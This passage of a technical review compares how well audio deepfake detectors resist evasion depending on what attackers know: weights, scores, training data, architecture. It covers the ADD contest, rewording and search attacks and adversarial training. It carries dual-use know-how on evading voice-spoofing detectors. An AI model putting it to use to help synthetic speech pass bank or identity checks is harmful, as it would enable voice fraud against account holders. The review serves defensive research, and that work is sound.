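| Small light convolutional network | 6.2% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation network | 6.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

The large network would have accepted at least 93% of the most heavily altered clips at the threshold that gave its original EER. Listeners could not hear the alterations. Five people compared 50 pairs of original and altered clips, trying to pick the clip that matched a reference, and were right 48.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Both clips in each pair were synthetic, so the test does not show that either sounded human.

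*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested twelve detectors on five datasets. For the six that take the sound wave directly, the strongest attack raised the average EER from 30% to 87%. Cruder changes that require no knowledge of the detector also raised it, to 47% for added noise and 42% for storing the samples less precisely. Some of the cruder changes, such as shifting the pitch by an octave, would be easy to hear. Even so, some of an attack's effect may come from disturbing the clip at all, so researchers should also test changes of the same size that make no use of the detector.

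The benchmark's results for the other six detectors, which take spectrograms as input, are less reliable because some of the reported figures contradict each other. The paper reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random real clip scores higher than a random synthetic one. For one detector under attack, it gives an AUC of 0.51 and an EER of 24%, but an EER of 24% implies an AUC of at least 0.58. Several other pairs of figures are impossible for the same reason.

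In the 2019 experiment, clips altered to fool one detector could also fool the others, so an attacker does not always need the target's weights. In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Google compared attacks with three levels of access to four detectors: AASIST, AASIST-L, RawNet2 and a related graph network. They trained the detectors on the training portion of ASVspoof 2019, then tested the attacks on 100 synthetic clips each from that dataset's test portion, WaveFake and In-the-Wild. The last two datasets contain speech unlike the training data.

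With full access, the attacks succeeded on 60% to 100% of the 2019 clips, depending on how the researchers tuned the attacks, and on almost all clips from the other two datasets. With access only to scores, they got almost every 2019 clip past RawNet2 and about 60% past each of the other detectors. On the other two datasets, they got more than 90% of clips past every detector. Having the weights as well as the scores therefore helped an attacker little, at least on unfamiliar speech. However, the score-only attacks could query the detector thousands of times per clip, and they tended to change the clips more than attacks that used the weights.

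To simulate an attacker with no access, the researchers tested clips that had fooled one detector on the others. Success depended mainly on how well the target detector already handled that kind of speech. RawNet2 was extremely vulnerable on WaveFake whichever attack they used, while AASIST and AASIST-L were weaker than the other two on In-the-Wild. The study gives error rates on unaltered speech only for the 2019 data, so some of these clips might have passed unaltered.

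Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) give figures in *Malafide* that allow a closer comparison. They designed one filter for each synthesiser instead of altering each clip separately. The filter works somewhat like an equaliser, suppressing the frequencies where the detector finds artefacts, and the attacker can apply it to new sentences in real time. They made filters using AASIST, RawNet2 and a detector built on the self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0, then tested every filter on all three. The table gives the highest EER that any filter length produced.

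| Target | No filter | Filter made with another detector | Filter made with the target | Gain from knowing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 2.4% | 13.9% | 11.5 points |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 23.9% | 22.0% | −2.0 points |
| Self-supervised detector | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.7 points |

All three detectors were trained to detect spoofing on the same public data, so the last column estimates how much the target's architecture and weights help an attacker who already has that data. They helped a lot against AASIST and the self-supervised detector, but not against RawNet2, which an AASIST filter fooled at least as well as a RawNet2 filter did. That AASIST filter was long, and long filters add audible reverberation, so some of RawNet2's errors may be a reaction to distortion in general.

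When attacked with its own weights, the self-supervised detector did only slightly better than AASIST. Its advantage was much clearer in systems that combined a detector with a speaker verifier. Filters made with each detector's own weights raised the combined EER from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST and from 2.6% to 7.0% with RawNet2, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the self-supervised detector. Panariello and colleagues think fooling this detector takes so much distortion that the verifier no longer recognises the voice.

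That comparison may overstate the self-supervised detector's resistance, because the researchers used the same filter length for every system. At that length, the detector's EER on its own was 6.8%, about half its maximum. It was also trained on outside recordings that the other detectors did not use, so its resistance may be due to its data as much as its design.

An attacker might know everything about a detector except its weights. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests nearly this situation for speech recognition, using a substitute model that differs from the target only in its random training seed. Attacks developed on the substitute were still less effective against the target than attacks developed with the target's own weights. The target used a defence intended to stop attacks from transferring, so the gap might be smaller for an ordinary system.

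### Does copying the architecture help?

The 2019 experiment by Liu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on the role of architecture in speech detectors. Clips altered to fool a large version of a light convolutional network fooled a small version more often than they fooled a squeeze-and-excitation network. The researchers concluded that attacks transfer much more easily between models with similar architectures.

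But the small light convolutional network was generally also the easier target when the attacker had the detector's actual weights. Under the moderate limit, for example, its EER reached 73.6%, against 62.7% for the squeeze-and-excitation network. It may be more fragile whichever lookalike the attacker uses. The two light convolutional networks also shared a training objective that the third detector did not use, so the results do not isolate the effect of the layers.

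A fairer test would attack the same target using different lookalikes. The lookalikes should also be similar in size, because attacks made with the large network transferred better than attacks made with the small ones. The cleanest comparison would therefore use the two small detectors, which are nearly equal in size, as lookalikes for attacking the large one. Liu and colleagues ran both of these attacks but do not discuss which worked better.

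Kassis and Hengartner later attacked two light convolutional networks, called "half" and "full", using lookalike models trained on different speakers from the targets. The table shows how many altered clips passed both the detector and a speaker verifier under the tightest limit on how much the audio could change.

| Target detector | Lookalike from the same family | Squeeze-and-excitation lookalike |
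|---|---|---|
| "Full" light convolutional network | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| "Half" light convolutional network | 37.3% | 46.3% |

For both targets, the lookalike from the other family worked better, even under all three looser limits. The pattern was less consistent for a second set of lookalikes, trained on other synthesisers. In that set, the squeeze-and-excitation lookalike was slightly better against the "full" network (17.6% versus 15.1%) but much worse against the "half" network (29.0% versus 45.4%). Matching the family is evidently not a reliable way to choose a lookalike. However, the same-family lookalikes were not exact copies, so an attacker who knew the target's precise layout might do better.

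Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than the other between related detectors. AASIST shares its first layers with RawNet2. In the *Malafide* experiment, the best AASIST filter raised RawNet2's EER to 23.9%, while the best RawNet2 filter raised AASIST's only to 2.4%. Cui and colleagues' vocoder attack did transfer from RawNet2 to AASIST, so the result also depends on how much the attacker can change the speech.

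A detector's input features may matter more than its layers. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one type of image-style network on spectrograms and two kinds of cepstral coefficients, and a version of RawNet on the sound wave. All the detectors used the same training data.

| Attack made with | Success on detectors using spectral features | Success on the sound-wave detector |
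|---|---|---|
| A detector using spectral features | 96–100% | 0% |
| The sound-wave detector | 39–99% | 100% |

Changing details of the spectral features, such as the number of coefficients, lowered the average transfer rate by only about 1 percentage point. Switching to the sound-wave detector stopped the attacks completely. That switch changed both the input and the network, so Deng and colleagues cannot tell which one stopped the attacks. Their results show that attacks can fail to transfer even when the detectors share training data.

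An attack made with one version of a detector can fail against another version of the same design. Attacks made with the original RawNet succeeded about 1% of the time when the researchers shortened the altered clips to fit RawNet models that take shorter inputs. This is partly because cutting a clip can damage the alteration. Attacks made with spectral detectors mostly still worked on other spectral detectors after the same cut, but attacks made with the sound-wave detector were more sensitive to it. An attacker who copies a detector's layers but gets its input length wrong could gain little.

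### What the training data contributes

The three detectors in the 2019 experiment by Liu and colleagues were trained on the same recordings, which may be why the attacks transferred so readily. Kassis and Hengartner tried similar attacks on spectrograms, using lookalike detectors that differed from the targets in both architecture and training recordings. Attacks that used a lookalike's own weights often fooled that lookalike, even after the researchers turned the altered spectrograms back into sound. Against the separate targets, acceptance never rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. The training data could explain the contrast, but this is unproven because the two studies used different measures of success and may have rebuilt the sound differently.

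*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) varies architecture and data separately, for detectors of fake faces. These are the success rates of its strongest attack:

| What the attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target itself, including its weights | 99.6% |
| Different architecture, same training data | 89.8% |
| Same architecture, different training data | 65.1% |
| Different architecture and training data | 66.7% |

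Using the right architecture did not help an attacker who lacked the right training data, with a success rate of 65.1% with the architecture and 66.7% without it. Using the right data raised the success rate by 23 points for an attacker with the wrong architecture. Access to the target detector itself added another 10 points for an attacker who already had the data, but that gain includes the benefit of the weights as well as the architecture.

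This is the closest available test of leaking only a detector's architecture, and it suggests that the harm may be small. The result may not hold for speech, especially if an attacker can learn from the architecture whether the detector uses spectral features or the raw waveform. Two collections of fake faces may also differ more than two collections of synthetic speech, which would exaggerate the importance of training data.

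Knowing the training data can mean having the same recordings or only knowing which synthesisers produced the fake ones. Kassis and Hengartner tested the latter using attacks on the sound wave. One attacker trained lookalikes on speech from the synthesisers behind the target's training data, while the other used different synthesisers. Across six pairings of lookalike and target, the first attacker succeeded 37.1% of the time on average and the second 37.6%, and each did better in three pairings.

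The second attacker had a different advantage, though, because its lookalikes had learned from the same synthesisers that produced the clips for the attack. This made them better at finding the flaws in those clips. The two advantages may have cancelled out. The experiment shows that an attacker can do without the target's list of synthesisers, but having the list might still help.

The list could also help an attacker choose a synthesiser. In *FoeGlass* (2026), TTS clips designed to fool one detector usually fooled other detectors more often than ordinary TTS clips did. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 resisted clips made with VITS relatively well, because that dataset includes VITS speech. An attacker who knew this could choose another synthesiser. Liu and colleagues at Google recommend keeping the composition of the training data secret for this reason, although they did not compare attackers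 with and without this knowledge.

### How better methods can replace knowledge

A leak is also less valuable if attackers can do well without it, and they can improve their results by combining several lookalike detectors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures Using Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked each of four detectors using the other three. Their new way of combining lookalikes raised the success rate by 4% to 30% in relative terms, depending on the target. Deng and colleagues also found that attacks built on several detectors transferred better on average, succeeding 86.1% of the time compared with 79.8% for attacks built on one. But the combined attacks failed against sound-wave detectors with a different input length.

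The newest results are mixed. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* reports an average success rate of 89% against unseen detectors of synthetic singing, across three architectures and eight self-supervised models. According to the paper, older gradient methods transferred poorly because they push a clip along the direction most closely tied to synthesis artefacts in the lookalike detector, where other detectors can easily pick up the change. A method that avoids this direction could make a detector's exact design less important to the attacker.

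In *MixedTruth*, by contrast, a lookalike based on the self-supervised model WavLM was of limited use against the paper's new detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could change its decision almost every time under the same limit on the alteration. The detector also classifies background sound as real or synthetic, and alterations made with the lookalike did not transfer to that part of its decision. Even attacks that appeared to succeed could be useless in practice, because the altered clips kept only about 52% of their content on average.

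### How the parts compare

Access to the weights matters most, but its advantage over a good lookalike model ranges from nothing to most of the attack's success. Kassis and Hengartner found one of the largest gaps. Under the tightest limit, about 3% of unaltered clips passed both the verifier and the detector. Attacks made with lookalikes raised this to 37% on average, and attacks succeeded almost every time when the attacker had the system's weights. That last result comes from the attacker's own lookalikes rather than the separate targets, and the gap combines the effects of architecture, weights and training recordings for both the detector and the verifier.

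| What the attacker learns | What it adds | How firmly researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the architecture | Often near-certain success when the attacker can alter the digital file freely; sometimes no gain over a good lookalike | Firmly for the vulnerability, across many detectors; the size of the gain varies widely |
| Scores | Nearly as much as the weights on unfamiliar speech, if the attacker can make thousands of queries | One laboratory study of four related detectors, by Liu and colleagues at Google |
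| Input features | Possibly the difference between near-total transfer and none | A very large effect in Deng and colleagues, but the network changed too |
| Training recordings | A closer lookalike; worth 23 points against detectors of fake faces | One controlled experiment outside speech, and indirect evidence within it |
| Synthesisers used in training | No clear gain in building a lookalike; may help in choosing a synthesiser | One speech experiment in which each attacker had a different advantage |
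| Layout of the layers alone | Anything from a modest gain to none | Weakly; the speech results conflict, and the fake-face experiment found no gain without the right data |

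## How much does keeping a detector secret protect it?

Keeping a detector secret denies attackers its weights, the part most useful to them, but leaves other ways to attack. In a 2023 contest, hidden detectors accepted slightly more synthetic speech than one the organisers had released. Researchers have also fooled detectors without knowing their internals by rewording the text, searching for sentences that pass, and developing attacks on substitute detectors with different architectures.

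### A contest with hidden and released detectors

The Audio Deepfake Detection challenge (ADD) sets teams that synthesise speech against teams that detect it. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second edition. In each of two rounds, synthesis teams produced 499 Mandarin sentences in each of two voices. The voices came from a public collection of 85 hours of speech that the teams also used for training, so no team had to clone an unfamiliar voice from a short recording. The clips were then tested on the detection teams' models. The synthesis teams knew neither the architecture nor the weights of these models.

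In round two, the organisers also released a RawNet2 detector from the ASVspoof 2021 challenge and scored each team against it separately. They wanted to give the teams a specific target to deceive, according to a later paper also called *ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

The contest measures an attacker's results by the deception success rate:

deception success rate = wrong decisions ÷ (number of clips × number of detectors)

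If ten detectors each judge 1,000 synthetic clips, and 3,300 of their 10,000 decisions are false acceptances, the rate is 33%. Each detector uses the threshold that gives its own equal error rate (EER), so the rate is the average false acceptance rate at those thresholds. The table gives the round-two results for six teams and the mean for all 11 teams with scores in that round.

| Synthesis team | Against the hidden detectors | Against the released detector |
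|---|---|---|
| A01 | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| A02 | 27.8% | 77.1% |
| A03 | 51.6% | 23.5% |
| A04 | 36.3% | 51.3% |
| A06 | 36.7% | 9.3% |
| A10 | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Mean of 11 teams | 32.8% | 28.2% |

Only four teams did better against the released detector, and one of them, A01, did so by just 0.2 points. If exposure had made that detector much easier to fool, most teams should have done better against it. The difference between the two means has a standard error of about 7 points across the teams, so it could easily be chance.

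RawNet2, the exposed detector, accepted 77% of Team A02's speech, but this may not be because it was exposed. *The NeteaseGames System for fake audio generation task* (Zhan, Zhang and Yu, 2023) describes a conventional synthesiser with a HiFi-GAN vocoder and does not mention using the released detector. RawNet2 may have been bad at recognising this synthesiser's speech. The 28% is an average over many hidden detectors, and some of them may have accepted as much of A02's speech as RawNet2 did.

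The overall winner, A01, did equally well against both. Its synthesiser combines Tacotron 2 with the WaveRNN vocoder (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *An End-to-End Multi-Module Audio Deepfake Generation System for ADD Challenge 2023*). Speech from a similar combination in the ASVspoof 2019 data was hard for the Gaussian mixture baseline to detect.

### An attack that worked only in rehearsal

Team A03 attacked the released detector, RawNet2, directly, using its weights as well as its architecture. The team synthesised each sentence, converted it to the target voice and then altered the sound wave to raise RawNet2's score (Hua, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Description of a Multi-Stage Audio Spoofing System in ADD Challenge 2023*). In the team's tests, the average score rose from about 0.00001 to 0.99. The organisers had said that a clip needed only 0.1 to pass, so the team expected a success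 rate of 100%, but the contest result was 23%.

Hua and colleagues suspect that their last step, which made the pauses and background sound more like those of real recordings, may have disturbed the alteration made before it. They say they are not confident in this explanation, and a difference between their copy of the detector and the organisers' set-up could have had the same effect. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, shortening a clip could ruin an alteration computed for a sound-wave detector, which makes the first explanation plausible.

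A03 lost first place because of this failure. The released detector counted for 24% of the final score, and by that formula A03 would have won with a success rate of just over 38% against it. A real attacker with the weights could have noticed the problem by running the finished clips through a private copy of the detector, if the copy matched the system in use.

Hua and colleagues also tested 1,000 clips on three other detectors. The alteration alone, which drew on what the team had learned from one exposed detector, raised the average EER only slightly, from 35.8% to 37.0%. The final processing alone, a general improvement to the recordings that used no information about any detector, raised it from 35.8% to 52.0%. The team came first against the hidden detectors in both rounds.

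### What the contest can't show

The contest compared different detectors, so, like Yuan and Duan's experiment, it can't isolate the effect of disclosure. The released detector came from a challenge based mainly on English speech, while the hidden ones were trained on Mandarin data with fake clips from six vocoders. The organisers apparently gave RawNet2 a fixed threshold, whereas the hidden detectors' thresholds depended on the labels of the test clips.

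It is also unclear how hard each team tried to exploit the release. Because hidden detectors determined 76% of the score, a team could reasonably have ignored the exposed one and worked on better speech. The hidden detectors were not entirely secret either. Their training data was the same as in the previous year's contest, so a synthesis team could have used it to build a similar detector.

The organisers could have learned more by running RawNet2, the released detector, on the round-one clips, which the teams made before the release. If success against RawNet2 had risen between rounds while success against the hidden detectors stayed flat, the release would have been the likely cause. Yi and colleagues report no such test. Among the ten teams that competed in both rounds, average success against the hidden detectors fell slightly, from 35.6% to 32.6%.

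The hidden detectors were also poor at detecting Mandarin fakes in general, which is why they let a third of the synthesis teams' speech through. Thirty detection teams submitted results in round two, and their EERs averaged about 33%, with a best of 13%. The synthesis teams' 33% success rate at the same thresholds therefore means that their speech was about as likely to pass as the other fakes in the test, many of which came from ordinary commercial synthesisers.

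The first contest, a year earlier, is clearer evidence against relying on secrecy. *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the deception success rate and used only hidden detectors. Fourteen synthesis teams averaged a success rate of 56.1%, and the best reached 93.8%. These detectors were better than those of 2023. The 21 detection teams with round-two results had an average EER of about 17% on a test set in which only a small minority of clips came from the synthesis teams. The synthesis teams' speech was thus roughly three times as likely to fool a detector as a typical fake was, although the teams had no access to the detectors.

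Some of that success may have come from speech that was unusual rather than convincing. The organisers checked the clips for intelligibility and resemblance to the target, to stop teams from submitting interference. Even so, they concluded that low-quality and unfamiliar fakes easily fool detectors. A bank's verifier, or an employee listening to the call, might have rejected some of the most successful clips.

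### Rewording the text

The contest teams had to use the sentences they were given. An attacker who can choose the words can also try changing them to evade the detector. *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, TAPAS, that replaces words in a sentence with others of similar meaning, synthesises the result and keeps the changes that make the detector more likely to classify it as real. The synthesiser stays the same. TAPAS needs the detector's scores but not its architecture, weights or training data.

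One commercial detector caught 95% of the clips from a commercial synthesiser before the sentences were reworded and 32% afterwards. The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 100%, but the detector reached that only with two other synthesisers. It still caught between 70% and 98% of the reworded clips from those two and a third. A second commercial detector never caught less than 96%, partly because it labels most speech as fake, including real speech. Each figure comes from only 100 sentences. Against three open-source detectors, rewording got between 0% and 95% of the previously caught clips accepted, depending on the detector, the synthesiser and the voice.

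Synonyms can matter to a detector that receives only sound because different words contain different sounds, and the detector may learn accidental links between a clip's text and its label. Nguyen and colleagues found that the fake clips in the ASVspoof 2019 training data have longer and less predictable sentences than the real ones. They retrained two detectors on a subset in which real and fake clips shared the same texts, and rewording still let fake clips evade them 36% and 47% of the time. The imbalance therefore can't be the whole explanation, although training on less than a fifth of the original data may have weakened the detectors in other ways.

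Trying many versions of each sentence could account for much of the attack's success. TAPAS made about 60 queries per sentence. If every version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 60 would pass is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Against the commercial detector that initially caught 95% of synthetic clips, the search succeeded with only 66% of the sentences the detector had caught. Some queries only measured which words mattered, and versions of the same sentence probably tend to pass or fail together. Still, a detector that misses one clip in 20 offers little protection against someone who can test 60 versions and submit the best one.

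This attack is less practical against a bank. An attacker can't reword a fixed passphrase, and rewording free conversation could make it sound strange. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether listeners would notice. In their example of a scam call, the program changed "immediately" to "succinctly" and "hospital" to "convalescent". The attacker also needs the detector's scores, which a bank has no reason to give a caller. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead predict which rewordings will work from features of the speech. Their best predictor had an F1 score of 76.5%, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But its inputs included the detector's internal representation of the voice, so it would not work for a fully confidential detector.

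An attack's success rate at a fixed threshold can also make a shift in scores look larger than it is. For one open-source detector and synthesiser, rewording raised the equal error rate from 32.7% to 42.9%. The detector already separated real and synthetic speech poorly, so a moderate shift pushed many clips across the threshold.

### Searching for sentences that pass

*FoeGlass*, published in June 2026, drops the requirement to keep the original meaning. A language model writes a short text, a synthesiser speaks it, and the detector scores the clip. The model then uses the score to write another text. A second measure flags clips that are too similar to earlier ones, so that the model doesn't keep repeating one success. For comparison, the same model wrote natural-sounding texts without feedback.

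The search made 500 clips for each pairing of a detector and a synthesiser, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. In one of the best results, a detector accepted 2% of a voice-cloning synthesiser's ordinary clips and 96% of the clips from the search. With the same synthesiser, another detector's acceptance rate stayed at about 4%. With a different synthesiser, a large recent detector's rate rose from 0.6% to 27%.

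These rates count every clip that the search produced, including the failures, whereas TAPAS counts a sentence as a success if any version passes. Getting lucky over many attempts therefore can't explain a rise to 96%. The language model must have found kinds of text that the detector nearly always accepts when this synthesiser speaks them, even though it had no information about why the detector accepts them.

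Many of the successful texts were small talk about dinner, weekend plans or a recent trip. They show that the detectors miss some synthetic speech, but a fraudster has to say specific things, such as asking for a transfer or answering a security question. The experiments also did not require the voice to match a particular customer or pass a verifier. They included no commercial detectors, so the results don't show how well the search would work against a bank.

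Three of the four main detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted between 96% and 100% of the ordinary clips from one small open synthesiser. An attacker could have evaded them by choosing that synthesiser, with no search or queries. Three of the four detectors trained on a different dataset rejected all of its ordinary clips, so the weakness came largely from the training data.

Liu and colleagues at Google had already shown that an attacker who alters the sound can do nearly as well with a detector's scores as with its weights. TAPAS and *FoeGlass* extend this to attackers who don't alter the finished recording. Their clips are the normal output of a synthesiser, with no added disturbance to detect.

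### Practising on lookalikes with other designs

An attacker who gets no answers from the target can still use public models. *DoubleDeceiver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this against a detector and a speaker verifier together. The researchers cloned the voices of 40 people from one short recording each, generated 100 sentences in each voice, and altered the audio to pass a substitute detector and a substitute verifier. They then submitted the clips to a target detector and verifier with different architectures. They had not queried the targets before this test, and they fixed the thresholds beforehand.

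The table averages the results over the pairings of lookalike and target verifiers. The last two rows use different lookalike detectors.

| What the clips had to pass | No alteration | Smallest alteration | Largest alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, AASIST as lookalike | 0.1% | 64% | 99% |
| Detector and verifier, AASIST as lookalike | About 0% | 60% | 96% |
| Detector and verifier, light convolutional network as lookalike | About 0% | 78% | 92% |

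Unaltered cloned voices passed the target verifiers 59% of the time on average, but the detector stopped almost all of them. After the smallest alteration, an average of 69% passed both checks. The most successful combination of models and alteration size for the attacker reached 98.3%. Zhang and colleagues report no listening test. A person might well hear the largest alterations as noise, so the results for the smallest alteration are more relevant to a login that a human may review.

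AASIST was more accurate on ordinary fakes than the other lookalike detector, a light convolutional network, with an EER of 2.65% against 6.34%. But when the alterations were small, attacks developed on AASIST transferred less well to the target, so an attacker does not need the best available detector to practise on. The light convolutional network takes cepstral features, as the published version of the target does, while AASIST takes the sound wave. The result fits the evidence that shared input features help an attack transfer, although the two lookalikes also differ in other ways.

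This is strong evidence that hiding the architecture and weights may not be enough, but weaker evidence about a fully confidential detector. All three detectors were public models for the ASVspoof 2019 data, so the lookalikes were probably trained on the same recordings as the target. Kassis and Hengartner, whose lookalikes were trained on different speakers from the target, averaged 37% under their tightest limit. The two studies used different systems and limits, but the gap is in the direction expected if shared training data helps. Zhang and colleagues also attacked only one target detector and submitted digital files without sending them over a phone line.

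### What secrecy buys

The best-supported benefit of secrecy is that an attack developed on a lookalike loses some of its strength against the real detector. Panariello and colleagues' filters, for example, fooled AASIST far more often when made with its own weights. Hua and colleagues' alteration moved RawNet2's average score across almost the whole scale but hardly affected three other detectors. *DoubleDeceiver* shows that little protection may remain when the attacker has a good lookalike. An operator can't count on an attack losing a particular amount of strength, because the loss depends on which lookalike the attacker chooses.

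Secrecy may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying, even when it greatly lowers the attacker's success rate. Suppose 37% of clips made with a lookalike detector pass. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with three attempts would have a 75% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower because clips made with the same lookalike are likely to fail together. The protection still depends on how many attempts the operator allows, as well as on what the attacker knows.

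Secrecy also makes an attack take more work. In the search experiments, rewording took about 60 queries and between 11 and 84 seconds per sentence, *FoeGlass* made 500 clips per run, and the Google attacks could use thousands of queries for a single clip. None of this takes much computing time. The main obstacle is that an attacker without a private copy of the detector has to send the queries to the operator's system, where the operator may notice them, limit them or return no scores.

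The effort an attacker needs may also fall sharply after the first success. *FoeGlass* reports that clips made to fool one detector often fooled others, so an attacker can do much of the search on a public detector. A synthesiser retrained against a detector, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment, can produce any number of new sentences without further queries. In that case, secrecy makes the first attack harder but does little to hinder later ones.

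The evidence that secrecy delays attackers is indirect, because none of these studies timed one attacker with the internals and another without them. But an attacker who can't rehearse on the real detector must either accept uncertainty about which clips will pass or risk testing them in live calls. Even with access to the detector, Hua and colleagues lost most of the success they expected from rehearsal when they entered the contest. An attacker working from a lookalike can also be misled by its differences from the real detector, and has fewer ways to discover those errors. The length of the delay is unknown, and it may end suddenly if the model leaks or a new synthesiser passes the detector.

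Secrecy offers almost no protection against that last possibility. Team A02 got 77% of its speech past RawNet2, apparently using an ordinary synthesiser, and some detectors in *FoeGlass* accepted every ordinary clip from a synthesiser that anyone can download.

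## How should a detector be secured if its design may leak?

An operator should assume that a detector's internals will leak when choosing and testing it, but still keep its weights and scores private, and never let a voice alone authorise anything important. Defences built into the detector can limit the damage from a leak, but researchers have tested most of them only against attackers who did not adapt to them.

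### Why weights make a poor key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of this idea, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Encryption can meet this standard because its designers put all the secrecy into the key, a short random number. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, a guess with one wrong bit reveals nothing useful, and the owner can replace a stolen key without changing the cipher.

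A detector's weights are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. But an attacker with similar training examples can learn similar weights, and unlike a copied key, these don't have to be exact to be useful. In *DoubleDeceiver*, most of the clips made using public models got past a detector the attackers had never queried. Replacing the weights is also less effective than replacing a key, because a retrained detector may keep many of its old weaknesses.

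The customer's voice can't serve as the key either. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), biometric characteristics are not secrets, because other people can often obtain them online or without consent. A login that relies on voice alone therefore has no secret to act as a key.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should be secure even when attackers know its design, is still a good rule for testing detectors. Secrecy can add protection if a detector already performs well against attackers who have its weights, but a single leak can make a detector ineffective if it relies on secrecy.

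### Who should have access to a detector?

Keeping a deployed detector's weights private makes attacks harder and costs its operator little.

The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults. Researchers examined public models and data and found that detectors rely on silence and fail on unfamiliar synthesisers. A bank that buys a closed detector may have only the vendor's word for its accuracy. Journalists, courts and small organisations also need detectors, and many of them can't build their own.

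In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya wrote that detection becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. They consulted people from universities, technology platforms, the media and civil society, and concluded that no single approach was best.

How to secure a detector depends largely on what it is for. A public tool for checking suspicious recordings has to show its result to anyone who uploads a clip, including an attacker. A bank can keep the detector's result private and tell the caller only whether the login succeeded.

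Releasing a detector also puts other operators at risk, because attackers can use it as a lookalike for those operators' detectors. The added risk is probably small if the released detector is another model trained on ASVspoof data, since attackers already have many of those. It could be larger for a detector trained on private recordings that resemble a bank's own.

A reasonable compromise is to publish a deployed detector's architecture and test results, give its weights only to vetted testers, and train it partly on private data. The evidence that architecture alone helps an attacker is weak, and outside testing has clear benefits. Google's researchers would also keep the composition of the training data secret. The compromise protects the detector less if most of its weights come unchanged from a public speech model.

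### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector while training it and add the altered clips, correctly labelled, to its training examples. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* on a detector built on Whisper, a public speech-recognition model. During training, they altered only frequencies above 4 kHz, where vocoders tend to leave many of their flaws.

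They then simulated attackers who knew everything about the detector, including its weights. One of these attackers also knew which frequencies the training had covered and changed only the others. The table gives the EERs.

| Attack | Undefended detector | Defended detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| First standard method | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Second standard method | 15.85% | 5.24% |
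| Changes only below 4 kHz | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The defence cut the EER by about two-thirds under every attack without reducing accuracy on unaltered clips. It adds no computation when the detector runs, because it uses attacks only during training.

The last row may not show the worst case. An attacker who could change all frequencies by up to the same amount could in principle do at least as well, since they could leave the high ones alone. The low-frequency attack also allowed larger changes than the first standard method, so the rise from 3.81% to 7.93% does not measure the benefit of knowing the defence. The attack altered the spectrogram inside the detector, whereas a real attacker has to submit sound. The defended detector also had a new component for compressing its features, which may account for some of the improvement.

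*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, the January 2026 benchmark on fake faces, tested adversarial training against attackers with different lookalikes. Its researchers trained five types of detector from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% altered images. Some detectors learned from three kinds of attack computed on their own architecture, and others learned from the same attacks computed on all five architectures. The table gives the average share of altered images that the detectors misclassified.

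| Attacker's lookalike and test images | No defence | Trained on attacks using its own architecture | Trained on attacks using all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, familiar faces | 85.7% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Different architecture, familiar faces | 68.7% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Same architecture, unfamiliar faces | 53.0% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Different architecture, unfamiliar faces | 55.8% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

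The researchers computed all the test attacks on the original, undefended detectors, so the fall from 85.7% to 1.1% applies only to an attacker with an outdated copy. An attacker with the new weights might do far better.

The defence was also weaker against kinds of attack missing from its training. When the researchers left out one of the three, that attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time if the attacker used a lookalike detector with the same architecture. This is still far below the 72% to nearly 100% success rate of the same attacks against undefended detectors.

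On unfamiliar faces, these two versions of adversarial training made the results slightly worse. The percentages include images that the detectors would have misclassified without any attack. The undefended detectors were already much less accurate on these faces, so ordinary errors probably account for a good part of the failures.

All the models in the benchmark were trained on the same image collection, and only the test images in its unfamiliar-face tests came from another. The attacker therefore had the defender's training data in these tests, although the benchmark describes them as cases where the attacker lacks it. This makes the 23-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar faces in the strongest attack poor evidence that knowing the training data helps an attacker.

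Developers can also train the detector further on speech from a synthesiser that has learned to evade detectors. This worked well for Shin and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues got a similar benefit from speech from several ordinary versions of one synthesiser. But one round of retraining doesn't show whether a synthesiser trained against the updated detector would evade detection again.

Retraining a detector to fix one weakness can make another worse. In *DeePen* (2025), retraining a detector on clips with added background noise raised its accuracy on clips with another kind of noise by 46.6 percentage points. Retraining on clips with added background music raised its accuracy on such clips by 18.2 points but lowered its accuracy on autotuned clips by 9.8 points. Developers therefore need to repeat the full set of tests after each repair.

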